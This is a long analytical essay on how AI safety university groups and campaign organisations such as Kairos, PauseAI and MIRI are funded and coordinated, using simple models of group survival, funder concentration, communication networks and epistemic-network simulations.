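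The academic calendar gives organisers little time. In 2026 VAISI, the group that Chin founded at the University of Virginia, scheduled its interest meeting for 26 August and closed applications for its introductory courses 11 days later. A new founder on the same timetable needs a room, a syllabus, facilitators and some money before most students are back on campus. Pathfinder's 2025 applications closed on 6 August, less than three weeks before a founder on that timetable would hold an interest meeting.

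Pathfinder covers only AI safety and policy groups. Kairos refers EA groups to CEA, which has its own group funding and an Organizer Support Program. Both Pathfinder and CEA fund groups and help the people running them, but they have differed over organizer pay. Pathfinder limits stipends to graduate students, which avoids part of the criticism that CEA's stipends drew.

CEA and Kairos are hard to compare by size because CEA counts the university groups it supports, while Kairos counts people. Kairos says that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, but another funder was probably already paying some of the added students before Kairos took over their grants.

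### When the founders graduate

An undergraduate who takes over a club in her second year has two or three years at most to run it, and many leaders hand over sooner. The size of a network of such clubs depends on how many close each year and how many open. If *s* is the share of this year's groups that are still meeting next year, and *b* is the number that founders start in between, then

groups next year = *s* × groups this year + *b*

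The number of groups stops changing when closures equal openings, which happens at *b* / (1 − *s*) groups. With 20 new groups a year (*b*) and 80 per cent annual survival (*s*), the network settles at 100 groups. If survival rises to 90 per cent, it settles at 200, because the closure rate halves and the average group lasts ten years instead of five.

Doubling the number of new groups would also lead to 200. This example of a network that starts with 60 groups shows how the two routes differ in speed and waste.

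| New groups a year | Yearly survival | Groups after five years | Eventual total | Closures a year by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 87 | 100 | 20 |
| 20 | 90% | 117 | 200 | 20 |
| 40 | 80% | 154 | 200 | 40 |

Recruiting founders works faster than improving survival, which matters to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years. But improving survival requires half as many founders, and half as many groups close. In practice, neither the founding rate nor the survival rate stays constant. New groups probably fail more often than old ones, and founders become harder to find as the most promising universities fill up. A recruiting drive could even lower survival if it signs up students who care less about running a group.

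No survival rate for these groups seems to be public. CEA's census figures give only net growth, which is compatible with different survival rates. A network that grows by 19 per cent in a year might have kept 90 per cent of its groups and added new ones equal to 29 per cent of the old total, or kept 80 per cent and added 39 per cent. Directories don't show survival either, because groups stay listed after they stop meeting. Kairos and CEA could each make a fair estimate by checking which of last year's groups are still active, and use it to decide whether to spend the next dollar on finding founders or on keeping existing groups.

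Handover is the obvious thing to improve. If half of all groups change leaders in a given year, 40 per cent of those changes cause the group to close, and groups close for no other reason, then 80 per cent of groups survive the year. Cutting the failure rate of handovers to 20 per cent would raise survival to 90 per cent, and so double the eventual size of the network.

The only evidence on what makes a handover succeed is organisers' experience, and no one has tested one method against another. PauseAI admits that in its early years a chapter could end because one or two main volunteers got busy or moved away. Its German chapter is now responsible for keeping each local group stable if the leader has to leave. Student clubs rarely have anyone above them to do that, but they can give possible successors real tasks before choosing among them, as Georgia Tech's group does. They can also choose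 early enough that the new leaders run meetings while their predecessors are still around to answer questions. Kairos gives its fellows a library of dozens of articles on running a group, so that less knowledge is lost when each cohort leaves.

Kairos is hiring regional organisers who will each serve several groups, and it plans residencies in which organisers learn from and support other groups. Regional organisers stay after students leave, so they could start looking for a group's next leader well before the outgoing leader's final exams. They would also be the closest this part of the network has come to having a layer of management.

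### Who pays, and who decides

Nobody can give a student club orders, but outside organisations fund it. The Seeding Initiative might find a second-year student to start a group and help her win a place on Pathfinder, which would supply a mentor and a budget. Her best members might go on to SPAR, a research training programme, or to a career workshop run by the Global Challenges Project. Kairos runs or funds all of these. Coefficient Giving has given Kairos $50 million for two years, and Kairos thanks it for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans. The founder can teach what she likes, but whether anyone looks for a founder at her university, and whether her members have a further programme to join, depends on what the 12 people at Kairos and a grantmaking team at Coefficient Giving think is worth funding.

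The latest estimate of funding concentration in EA movement-building is MacAskill's from 2023, which put the share supplied by one funder, now called Coefficient Giving, at about 70 per cent. The newsletter ChinaTalk puts Western philanthropy for AI safety as a whole at $250 million to $600 million a year, which would make Kairos's $25 million a year between 4 and 10 per cent of the total. These figures don't show Coefficient Giving's share of field-building, but its share among AI safety student groups is probably at least as high as the old 70 per cent, because Kairos is those groups' main source of money. Coefficient Giving is also spending more widely. Its new Project Tailwind offers founders of AI safety organisations up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build on it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

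A list of donors can make a network look less dependent than it is. The effective number of funders corrects for this by accounting for how much each one gives. It equals one divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the money. Economists use the same calculation to measure how concentrated a market is. Four funders who each give a quarter count as four. If one gives 70 per cent and three give 10 per cent each, the squares add up to 0.52 and the effective number is about 1.9, so the groups in that network are about as dependent as if they had two equal funders.

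In July 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) handed the funding of most AI safety university groups to Kairos. It had already passed its funding of EA groups to CEA. Open Philanthropy said it preferred to move its small grants to other organisations when it could, but had until then seen no clear candidate to take over the AI safety groups. It thought organisers did better with more active support than it had given them, and said its opinion of the groups' value hadn't changed. Kairos's Pathfinder programme replaced both Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship and Kairos's own mentoring programme, the Fieldbuilder Support Program.

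Decisions about individual groups moved to Kairos, a small organisation that works directly with organisers and can adapt to their needs. Little else changed, as Kairos intended. It said the bar for funding would be much the same, with slightly different criteria, and that groups would get similar amounts. But students lost the option of applying to a separate body for mentoring after Open Philanthropy had turned them down for funding, because Kairos now decides on both.

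People can disagree about whether such a transfer decentralises funding because the effective number of funders depends on whether they count grantmakers or the original sources of the money. Suppose the funder with 70 per cent gives half of its money to another organisation to distribute. Five bodies now make grants, with shares of 35, 35, 10, 10 and 10 per cent. The effective number rises from 1.9 to 3.6 if we count grantmakers, but stays at 1.9 if we count original sources. The transfer gives a student who has fallen out with one grantmaker another place to apply, but it does not protect any group in the network if the original donor loses interest.

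Even separate donors may run short of money at the same time. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported an AI model's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the wealth of Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's biggest donors, depends heavily on AI, as does that of AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation. In a crash they might all cut back together, and the effective number of funders would be close to one, however they had divided the funding before. Another respondent thought this might not matter, because AI safety money would be worth much less in a world where the companies had collapsed. That may be true of research, but a campaign group would disagree, because it would lose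 donations just when the companies were weakest.

In China, the law restricts funding more than donors' preferences do. A 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office there or work through an approved Chinese partner, supervised by the public-security authorities. ChinaTalk cites research by Shawn Shieh, who found that many Chinese non-profits went from raising 80–90 per cent of their money abroad to raising the same share at home. Independent AI safety work in China has almost no money because of this law and domestic rules that steer giving towards state-approved causes. A network that relies on American grants to student groups therefore can't simply use the same model in Beijing.

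### Campaigners and their budgets

PauseAI's global organisation says it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, which is a little over 1% of Kairos's grant.

 

In mid-2026 it warned that its money would run out in October. It said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. Its chapters mostly run themselves, so they could continue for a time without it, but they would lose its training and shared tools. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own finances.

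The shortage goes beyond PauseAI, according to Gates (2026) in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a roundup from November. Grassroots organisations are "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field, according to Gates, who wants money to reach them within weeks. Gates argues that groups that are always short of money get used to thinking small and pass up opportunities. The organisations wrote most of the roundup's entries about themselves, and nobody independently checked their claims. Gates also founded a campaign group, Humans in Control, and holds many of these views tentatively.

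A small budget doesn't prove that a group deserves a larger one, since funders may have decided that protest doesn't work. The campaigners' best evidence for more funding is that volunteers are arriving faster than PauseAI can take them in. More staff would probably turn some of them into active members, but the roundup doesn't show whether more members would change what governments do.

American tax law explains part of the gap. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity registered under section 501(c)(3), but the charity can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. Gates reports a shortage of both kinds of money, so tax can't be the whole explanation. Foundations may also worry about being held responsible for what happens at a protest they funded.

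Some campaigns have more money. *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile article from Protos, reports that Irreplaceable was offering $2,000 a week to organisers who would each coordinate about a dozen campuses for the October walkout. At that rate, PauseAI's survival budget would pay for fewer than three organisers a year. Protos found no donors named on Irreplaceable's public pages, and quotes an accusation of astroturfing, which means passing off a sponsor's campaign as spontaneous. Unions also pay organisers, and doing so doesn't make a protest fake, but a campaign that claims to speak for ordinary people would be easier to defend if it named its funders.

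More money is coming, though perhaps not to local groups. The Climate Emergency Fund says that over a third of its support in 2026 has gone to groups planning campaigns on data centres and AI. It funds new groups early, sometimes before they have a name, because a rezoning vote may take place before a grant cycle ends. Employees of AI companies are also becoming rich as their employers go public. Leicht warns in *The Flood* that they will find only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington able to use their money, and that those few have every reason to protect their position against rivals. Giving it all to them could provoke a backlash, so he wants donors to build up a wider range of recipients first. Leicht is writing about lobbying and elections, but local campaigns have the same difficulty, because a group that has been unable to afford staff has nobody to spend a large gift.

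### One careful funder or several

The case for relying on one careful funder is that it sees the whole field, so it can compare every applicant, notice when two groups are about to do the same thing, and investigate more thoroughly than a donor with little time. It can also refuse an applicant, which may protect everyone else. But outsiders can't learn much from a refusal without knowing the reasons. In 2024 *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* described a training programme that funders had declined to support in its existing form. One commenter put the chance that the funders had a good reason at more than 30 per cent, and asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp. Another defended the camp for working without established mentors, who were scarce. A published explanation would have helped both commenters and any donor considering funding the camp.

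One alternative is regranting, in which a donor gives money to people who know part of the field well and lets them choose the recipients, as Coefficient Giving does with Kairos. Another is to ask several people to judge the same applications, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its recommenders. The blogger Zvi, who has been a recommender three times, describes the experience in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025). In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applicants. By 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support. He couldn't seriously investigate them all, even working well beyond the required hours, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. Recommenders who are all short of time may fall back on the same reputations, which would make their judgements less independent than they look.

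Having several independent funders also makes it more likely that a harmful group gets money. Suppose three funders each wrongly refuse 30 per cent of good groups and wrongly accept 10 per cent of harmful ones. If they judge independently and any one of them can pay, a good group misses out only 2.7 per cent of the time, but a harmful group gets money 27 per cent of the time. The right number of funders therefore depends on how much damage a bad grant could do. A $500 grant for a reading group can do very little damage, and students would gain from having several places to ask for one. Funders should take longer to decide on a large grant to a campaign whose conduct affects the reputation of every other group.

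Small donors offer a different kind of independence. Astral Codex Ten says billionaires already fund most of the obvious causes, but some partisan organisations, and especially candidates, can't accept certain kinds of institutional money. Gates thinks less is covered, and says few people realise grassroots work has been left out. PauseAI France has staff on its own payroll and more than a hundred paying members, and PauseAI calls it its first self-supporting chapter. For the global organisation to raise its $300,000 the same way, 2,500 people would have to give $10 a month. That is a lot of donors for a group of its size, but a movement that hopes to persuade governments it has a mass following should be able to find them.

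Most small donors have no time to investigate, and Zvi advises them not to let the effort of checking stop them from giving. Many rely on lists like his. In December 2026, he wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) that he hadn't had time to update his list that year.

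## How groups coordinate without taking orders

Funders have some say over what local groups do, but most coordination between groups involves no money. An organiser finds out what others are planning and changes her own plans to fit. She may just read a forum, or she may sign a pledge to march in Washington if enough other people sign too.

### Forums and notice boards

The EA Forum and LessWrong are the easiest way for groups to share information with one another. Anyone can post a plan, a request or a complaint, and any reader who finds it useful can act on it. Popular newsletters also spread information, but an editor chooses what to include. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* advertised a protest outside San Francisco's AI companies. It also announced grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety funding opportunities where people can post evaluations and donors can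 see what others are considering.

Forum discussion can improve a plan before anyone has spent much on it. *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March*, a LessWrong post by the designer of a pledge page for a march in Washington, drew a long argument about where to hold the march. One reader preferred San Francisco, where many supporters already live, but withdrew the objection after an exchange with the designer, having decided that more people in total would travel to Washington.

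However, a post doesn't oblige anyone to respond. MacAskill observed that calls for EA to do something rarely lead to action unless they name the person or organisation that should do it, because nobody is responsible for EA as a whole. He also thought the EA Forum gave a skewed picture of the movement, since people who spend a lot of time online or hold strong views write so much of it. In the discussion of the march, a commenter pointed out that the organisers didn't seem to be working with PauseAI, which had far more experience of street protest, but only the organisers and PauseAI could do anything about that.

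### Calls, conferences and the arithmetic of links

On a call or at a conference, people can describe plans they wouldn't yet publish and hear objections immediately. According to MacAskill, most people in EA ask widely for feedback before starting a major project. Campaigners now have their own conferences. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) describes the first of its kind, which PauseAI US ran in Washington.

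The weakness of these meetings is that people who weren't there don't learn what happened. MacAskill suspects that EA suffered from this in 2020 and 2021, when it grew quickly while the pandemic kept people apart. Earlier members had learned in person how the movement made decisions, but newcomers had to guess, and many assumed that it worked like a company.

Meetings also take time, and how much depends on who has to talk to whom. If each of *n* groups keeps in touch with every other, the network needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so 100 groups need 4,950. If each group talks only to a central hub, 100 links are enough. A third design puts the groups into ten clusters of ten. The groups within each cluster all keep in touch with one another, which takes 45 links per cluster and 450 in all. One lead from each cluster also keeps in touch with the other nine leads, which adds 45 links, for a total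 of 495.

Suppose that each link takes an hour of conversation a month.

| Design for 100 groups | Links | Hours a month for an ordinary group | Hours a month for the busiest node | Most steps between two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair linked | 4,950 | 99 | 99 | 1 |
| One hub | 100 | 1 | 100 (the hub) | 2 |
| Ten clusters of ten | 495 | 9 | 18 (a cluster lead) | 3 |

Linking every pair of groups is the safest design. If one group closes, the other 99 can still talk directly, but no volunteer has 99 hours a month to maintain the links. A hub takes little time to maintain, and losing an ordinary group doesn't disconnect the others. But if the hub fails, all 100 groups lose touch with one another. In the clustered design, if a lead is lost, the other nine groups in its cluster can still talk to each other but not to the 90 groups outside it. That disconnects 810 of the 4,851 remaining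 pairs, or about one in six.

If each of the ten clusters also has a deputy, and the deputies all know one another, no single departure cuts anyone off. This adds only 45 links to the network. It would suit student groups, whose leaders leave on a known date.

One large call takes less time than many separate conversations, but if 100 groups share an hour, each gets 36 seconds to speak. Large calls are therefore better for making announcements than for finding out what local groups have learned. Faster communication is not always an advantage either, because mistakes spread through the same links as good ideas.

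### A network for Europe

In Europe, the obvious way to cluster AI safety groups is by country. Outside London, they are scattered across many languages and political systems. In 2025, an organiser planning to work from Zürich proposed connecting them at three levels. Local groups would meet in person. National organisations would support these groups, run courses and deal with researchers and politicians in their own country. An international network would connect the national organisations.

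To start the network, one national organisation would hold monthly calls with its neighbours, and the participants would publicise the calls and invite others. If that worked, they could give the network its own name and a full-time coordinator. The organiser considers the national organisations the most important part of the network, and gives examples of how they can begin. Volunteers started AI Safety Bulgaria in 2024 by running online courses, and later began building a community in Sofia. EA Switzerland grew out of a local group in Geneva. In France, students from four elite universities worked nationally from the start, and their organisation later gave rise to CeSIA, a national AI safety centre.

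The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) already exists for much the same purpose. The organiser praises its work but says it hasn't become the large coordinating network the proposal calls for, probably because it has too little money and the national organisations are too weak. If the second reason is right, more money for ENAIS alone wouldn't be enough, because a network of clusters needs leads and ENAIS can't connect national organisations that don't exist.

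The proposal would also give the network money to distribute. Its model is the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat and gives each of its local groups about $1,000 a year in basic funding, including groups in countries where it has no national organisation. A European AI safety network could make similar small grants. The network began as a monthly call between equals, but as a funder it would choose which groups to start, and those groups would have a reason to please it.

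The organiser had suggested that the network might at first run under the name of an existing national organisation. One reader thought this would mislead people and put them off. The organiser accepted that it might, but still thought using the name would be easier than starting with no reputation or contacts.

### Services that groups can ignore

MacAskill's main example of an academic field that nobody controls was his own, analytic philosophy. Many of its shared services began when one or two people offered something and others found it useful. One philosopher, working alone, created an influential ranking of graduate programmes. As MacAskill remembers it, the American Philosophical Association used to advertise jobs itself, until two philosophers built a better site and the association started using theirs.

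Providers of shared courses for AI safety groups learn from what organisers do. If organisers dislike a syllabus, they can teach another one, and the provider of the first will see its use fall. The provider doesn't need authority over the organisers. Directories and maps of the field work in the same way.

A mediocre service can last for years, however, because others see that it exists and assume the problem is solved. MacAskill described users complaining that the provider is doing a poor job, while the provider feels they are blaming her for failing at a duty she never accepted. If she stops, there may be no service at all.

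People sometimes start rival services. Emma Abele and James Aung thought that CEA was serving some student groups badly, so they founded the Global Challenges Project with funding from Open Philanthropy. They had to convince a funder because most of these services are free, so dissatisfied users can't finance a better one by switching to it.

### Do-ocracy

MacAskill called EA a do-ocracy, meaning that whoever takes on a task decides how to do it. Anyone can start a project without asking permission, as long as people remain "excellent to each other". In EA, he said, this means considering the effects on the rest of the movement and holding back from projects that most other people think are harmful, which is itself difficult.

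In such a movement, whether something exists often depends on whether somebody tried to start it, though outsiders may imagine that a strategy decided it. A participant in the debate over MacAskill's essay loved that EA worked this way, and said that most of its big organisations had started with a couple of people in a basement.

People who arrive later see only established organisations with staff and broad missions, and assume that those organisations have thought of everything. Someone who discovered EA in 2020 described thinking that any project worth starting must belong to people with better contacts and more expertise. Similarly, Lennart Heim, who works on AI governance, noticed that computing power mattered a great deal to AI development and that nobody seemed to be studying it. At first he thought he must be mistaken, because so many clever people would surely have noticed, but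 they hadn't.

The opposite failure is two people doing the same work without knowing about each other. Sometimes this is harmless. At a London protest in February 2026, a marcher started a chant that rhymed "we all die" with "pause AI". In the comments on *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a participant's account of the day, one commenter thought he might have invented it in San Francisco, and another said that people had come up with it independently several times. Two directories of local groups, however, take twice the work to maintain, and organisers may update only one.

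Encouraging people to take more initiative can't fix both failures. Suppose 20 people could each do a task that needs only one, and each decides independently whether to start.

| Chance that each person starts | Nobody does it | Exactly one person does it | Two or more do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| 10% | 12% | 27% | 61% |

Making everyone twice as likely to act cuts the risk of neglect by two-thirds but more than doubles the risk of duplication. The 5 per cent row shows the best 20 people can do without communicating, and even then the task gets exactly one volunteer only 38 per cent of the time.

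People can coordinate much better if they announce what they are working on where others will see it. Each announcement needs an expiry date, because volunteers get busy and drop things. If they don't withdraw their claim to a task, everyone else will assume someone is still working on it.

### Local knowledge without prices

The usual argument for leaving decisions to local groups is that they know things a central office can't. MacAskill gave the example of how to present EA in different countries. An organiser in Beijing knows the law on foreign funding, and an organiser at a small college knows which lecturer will lend her a room.

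This resembles an argument for markets that the economist Friedrich Hayek made in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He pointed out that knowledge of what people need and can supply is scattered among millions of them, and that no planner could collect it in time. Markets work without a planner because prices summarise this knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people who use tin start to use less of it, whether or not they know why it is scarce.

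MacAskill accepted that knowledge is local but denied that the rest of the argument applies to charities, because they have no prices to summarise that knowledge. Georgia Tech's AI safety group turned away about two in three applicants one autumn. A tutoring company with that much demand could raise its fees and hire more tutors, and competitors would notice its profits. When a free course gets more applicants than it can take, its organisers can publish the figures, as Georgia Tech's did, but nobody earns anything by responding to them. Grants are a poor substitute for prices because they reflect what a funder values, which may differ from what students need.

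He also argued that the case for government doesn't support central planning in EA, because no central body could tax EA's members or enforce its decisions in court.

The local-knowledge argument is strongest for decisions about how to run a group. It is much weaker for decisions about where the network should put its next organiser or its next $10,000, because a student in Atlanta can't compare her waiting list with one in Warsaw. If groups reported how many people applied, how many they accepted and how many facilitators they lacked, someone could publish the figures side by side without gaining any power over the groups. Like prices, the figures would help show where people and money were scarce, but they wouldn't give anyone a reason to move there.

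### One date, many organisers

Groups that disagree about a great deal can still agree on a date and a demand. Signing the same text commits them to even less, so groups that might struggle to plan a campaign together can still do it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI, has endorsements from PauseAI and ControlAI, as well as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

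The London march of 28 February 2026 required more of its partners. PauseAI wants a pause and Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies, but on the day they jointly asked the heads of AI companies to support a pause in principle. One estimate put the march at about 300 people at its peak, while Transformer gives Pull the Plug's own count of 500 for the whole day, including a public assembly afterwards. A group coordinating protests against data centres that weekend also supported the march.

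The partners brought different worries to the march. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* is by someone who fears that AI will kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about the technology. The writer felt that general hostility to big technology companies had drowned out the warning about extinction. One speaker attacked monopoly power and another objected to nuclear-powered data centres. About half the placards carried PauseAI's messages and a third carried Pull the Plug's, but the writer thought that speakers set the tone more than marchers did, and guessed that PauseAI had supplied few of the speakers. A commenter who had looked at the sign-ups guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. A chant telling "techbros" to get back in the basement led to a long argument in PauseAI UK's group chat.

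At the assembly, people at about a dozen tables discussed what should be done. Extinction came first in the final summary, followed by a long list of other concerns. The members of one table reported that the thing they could all agree on was letting people hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp.

A full-time PauseAI volunteer defended the joint march in the comments, arguing that it was aimed at the public, journalists and politicians, and that the larger crowd was worth a little dilution. People who worry that AI will take control of their lives may also come to worry that it will kill them. This is a reasonable bet for a movement whose previous London protest had attracted a few dozen people. The drawback is harder to see, because a head count doesn't include people who stayed away. The writer still thought well of PauseAI but would probably skip another march held jointly with a group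 the writer disliked.

Later in the year PauseAI UK organised a London march under its own name, and hundreds came. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes three of them, all worried about superintelligence. By then PauseAI could evidently draw a crowd without Pull the Plug. But the march followed months of alarming news about AI, so it is hard to say how much the February coalition had helped.

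The National Walkout to Freeze AI, on 20 October, spread the work much more widely. Its national organiser, Irreplaceable, had launched only in August. KQED describes the group's founders as climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions. Irreplaceable supplied the date, the slogan and a web page where anyone could register a walkout, and local hosts did the rest. In Boston, a separate sponsor, the Massachusetts AI Action Network, ran the event, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). Joining was easy enough that Irreplaceable added four national partners in the final week.

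The national demand was for a pause on new AI development until the public had more say in how AI is used, a share in the economic benefits and stronger safety protections. Local hosts adapted it freely:

- In Denver, the organiser held his rally outside the state's Public Utilities Commission. He called for a statewide moratorium and for limits on data centres, as Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reported.
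- In nearby Golden, an environmental engineering student led a walkout at her university. Her concerns included the climate and classmates who use AI to do their homework.
- At Florida A&M University, students working with the group Dream Defenders concentrated on surveillance, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*.
- In Boston, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association demanded "educators, not ed-tech", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026).

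Events took place in about 50 cities and campuses, but many seem to have been small. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, where a Saturday march in July had attracted about 350. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens at the State University of New York's Purchase campus. No national total seems to be public. If two or three dozen people were typical, the walkout drew about 1,200 to 1,800 people, though one big rally would raise that estimate considerably.

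This way of organising got protesters into dozens of local news markets within about two months of Irreplaceable's launch. It also left the demand for a freeze vague. A freeze could mean that companies stop training more powerful systems, that states stop approving data centres, or that schools stop buying AI products. The partners don't have to choose between these while politicians offer them nothing. If Congress restricted data centres but let companies keep training larger models elsewhere, climate groups might call it a victory, even though people who fear extinction would have gained very little. Irreplaceable can't require its partners to keep campaigning for the other demands.

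### Pledges that wait for other people

Many people would gladly join a march of 100,000 but not a march of 50. An assurance contract lets them make a pledge that becomes binding only if enough other people make it too, just as a crowdfunding page may charge nobody until the project reaches its target.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades, is using a conditional pledge to plan a march in Washington calling for an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence. MIRI will hold the march only if 100,000 people pledge to attend. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the pledge page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that large marches can be powerful but small ones can send the wrong message. If 100,000 people sign up, the organisers aim to give at least a month's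 notice. Otherwise, they will put their efforts into something else.

The page had 711 pledges when its designer appealed for sign-ups on LessWrong in early 2026. The designer hoped to pass 1,000, when visitors might begin to believe the march could happen. By the end of May, the latest count available, 1,056 people had pledged and 1,896 had asked for updates. The pledges were about 1 per cent of the target, and at the same pace the rest would take most of a century. The pace may well have changed, because the count predates the incidents and resignations that led many people to turn to PauseAI.

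The contract removes the fear of turning up alone. It does less to reduce the temptation to stay at home, since a person who expects 100,000 others to march can reasonably think they will manage without her. A pledge also doesn't guarantee attendance. One LessWrong reader said that even with 30 days' notice, fewer than half of all dates would be feasible. If 40 per cent of those who pledged turned up, 100,000 pledges would give MIRI a march of 40,000, and it would need 250,000 pledges to get 100,000 marchers.

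Readers also disputed the target of 100,000. One proposed starting with a march of 10,000 in an easier city and letting each march attract a larger one, citing Moscow in 2011. The designer replied that the first Moscow rally had drawn at least 50,000. The designer also expected a march of 10,000 to take almost as much work as one of 100,000, and said organisers would have to ask the same famous people for help twice. Another reader doubted that small protests do any harm, noting that Greta Thunberg began her school strike alone. PauseAI's progress in London supports the case for starting small. MIRI's public counter also has a drawback, because a legislator who sees 1,056 pledges out of 100,000, like one who sees a nearly empty square, may conclude that support is weak.

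The wording may also be keeping the count down. The organisers state on the page that they believe everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Several readers wanted a treaty or a slowdown but thought that claim was too confident. The designer, who was not speaking for MIRI, agreed that a march of this size would need a broader message and expected someone to rewrite the page if the march became a serious priority.

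Protesters have also asked AI companies to make a conditional promise. In March 2026, the group Stop the AI Race marched past three San Francisco companies with one demand, that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing if every other major lab does the same. According to SFist's *A 'Stop the AI Race' Rally and Protest Planned Saturday* (2026), the group was hopeful because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would be open to such a pause, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said he would "figure something out" if the two of them were the only ones racing.

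This pledge binds companies only if all of them agree, whereas MIRI needs only 100,000 people from a country of more than 300 million. SFist thought it impossible to get every Chinese company to agree. An executive who expects a rival to refuse therefore risks little by making the promise. The pledge could still be useful, because an executive who has publicly promised to stop if the others do can no longer cite the others' refusal to discuss it as a reason for not trying.

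## Models and experiments on how closely groups should be linked

If a student group tries a new course and reports on a forum that it failed, every other group may drop the idea, even if the course was good and the group just had a bad term. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have used simulations and laboratory games to study this problem, asking whether people looking for a good answer do better when they all see each other's results immediately. None of the studies described here observed AI safety groups, so applying them to such groups is guesswork, though some applications are more plausible than others.

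### Giving up on the better method

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) starts with an example of four medical researchers who know how well an established treatment works, but not whether a new one is better or worse. Each researcher works on the treatment she thinks is better, and only work on the new one produces evidence about it. The new treatment is in fact better, but the two researchers who try it, C and D, each get a slightly discouraging result. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so by Bayes' rule each such result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by two-thirds.

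| Researcher | Starting belief that the new treatment is better | If she sees only her own results | If everyone sees both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

If the researchers keep their results to themselves, D still favours the new treatment and keeps testing it, so she may yet discover that it works. If they share their results, the confidence of all four in the new treatment falls below one-half and they return to the old one, so nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. With these numbers, C and D will both be unlucky 16 per cent of the time.

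The full model, which Zollman took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, repeats this process with more agents:

1. Each agent starts with a random belief about whether the new method is better.
2. In each round, the agent uses the method it currently favours many times and counts the successes.
3. It sees its own count and the counts of the agents it has links to, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.
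4. The process stops when every agent uses the old method, since no new evidence can then arrive, or when every agent is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new method is better.

Zollman ran the simulation 10,000 times for each network he tested. In the cycle, agents sit in a ring and see only the neighbour on either side. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone. Agents in the cycle ended up with the better method more often, but when agents in the complete network reached it, they did so much faster. The wheel, a cycle with one agent at the centre linked to everyone, fell between the two in both speed and how often agents reached the better method.

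He then tested every possible network of three to six agents. Among the six-agent networks, the share of possible links that were present predicted accuracy better than any other common measure, and accuracy rose as that share fell. In four of the five most accurate networks, removing any one link would have split the network in two. Having some agents with many more links than others did not in itself affect accuracy. In this model, replacing a central hub with direct links between all the groups would therefore make premature agreement more likely.

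### A narrow range of cases

In Zollman's simulations, the old method succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the better one 50.1 per cent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports reruns with other values. With ten agents who each made 1,000 attempts a round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points once the better method succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

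The cycle's advantage in accuracy also shrank as the network grew. With 100 agents and the original tiny difference between the methods, the cycle reached the right answer every time and the complete network 99.12 per cent of the time. But the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network, and few people would wait that much longer for a gain of less than one percentage point.

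Having fewer links helps when there are few agents, each collects little data and the options are almost equally good. Rosenstock and her co-authors point out that this is odd advice, because people would be sharing less information exactly when it is scarce. They would rather have some agents who are stubborn or exploratory and keep testing a method that looks worse, or have everyone demand more data before abandoning it. Both remedies keep the method in use long enough for a fair test, and everyone still sees all the evidence.

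This is a good reply, but it requires more of people than a sparse network does. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that whether variety is worth having depends on how difficult the problem is, but adds that people left to themselves may explore too little. Testing an unpromising method is a sacrifice made for the group, much like the contributions in Olson's theory. In a sparse network nobody has to make that sacrifice, because people who have heard different evidence prefer different methods.

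### Rugged problems

Organisers usually make many choices that affect one another, rather than a single choice between two methods. Suppose the share of participants who finish a course depends on where they do the reading and how long the meetings last.

| | One-hour meetings | Two-hour meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Reading at home | 60% | 50% |
| Reading in the meeting | 40% | 80% |

If a group assigns reading at home and meets for an hour, changing only where people read or only how long they meet will lower its completion rate. If it changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements, the rate will stay at 60 per cent. Researchers call such a problem rugged because a graph of it has many peaks, and a group that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a low one.

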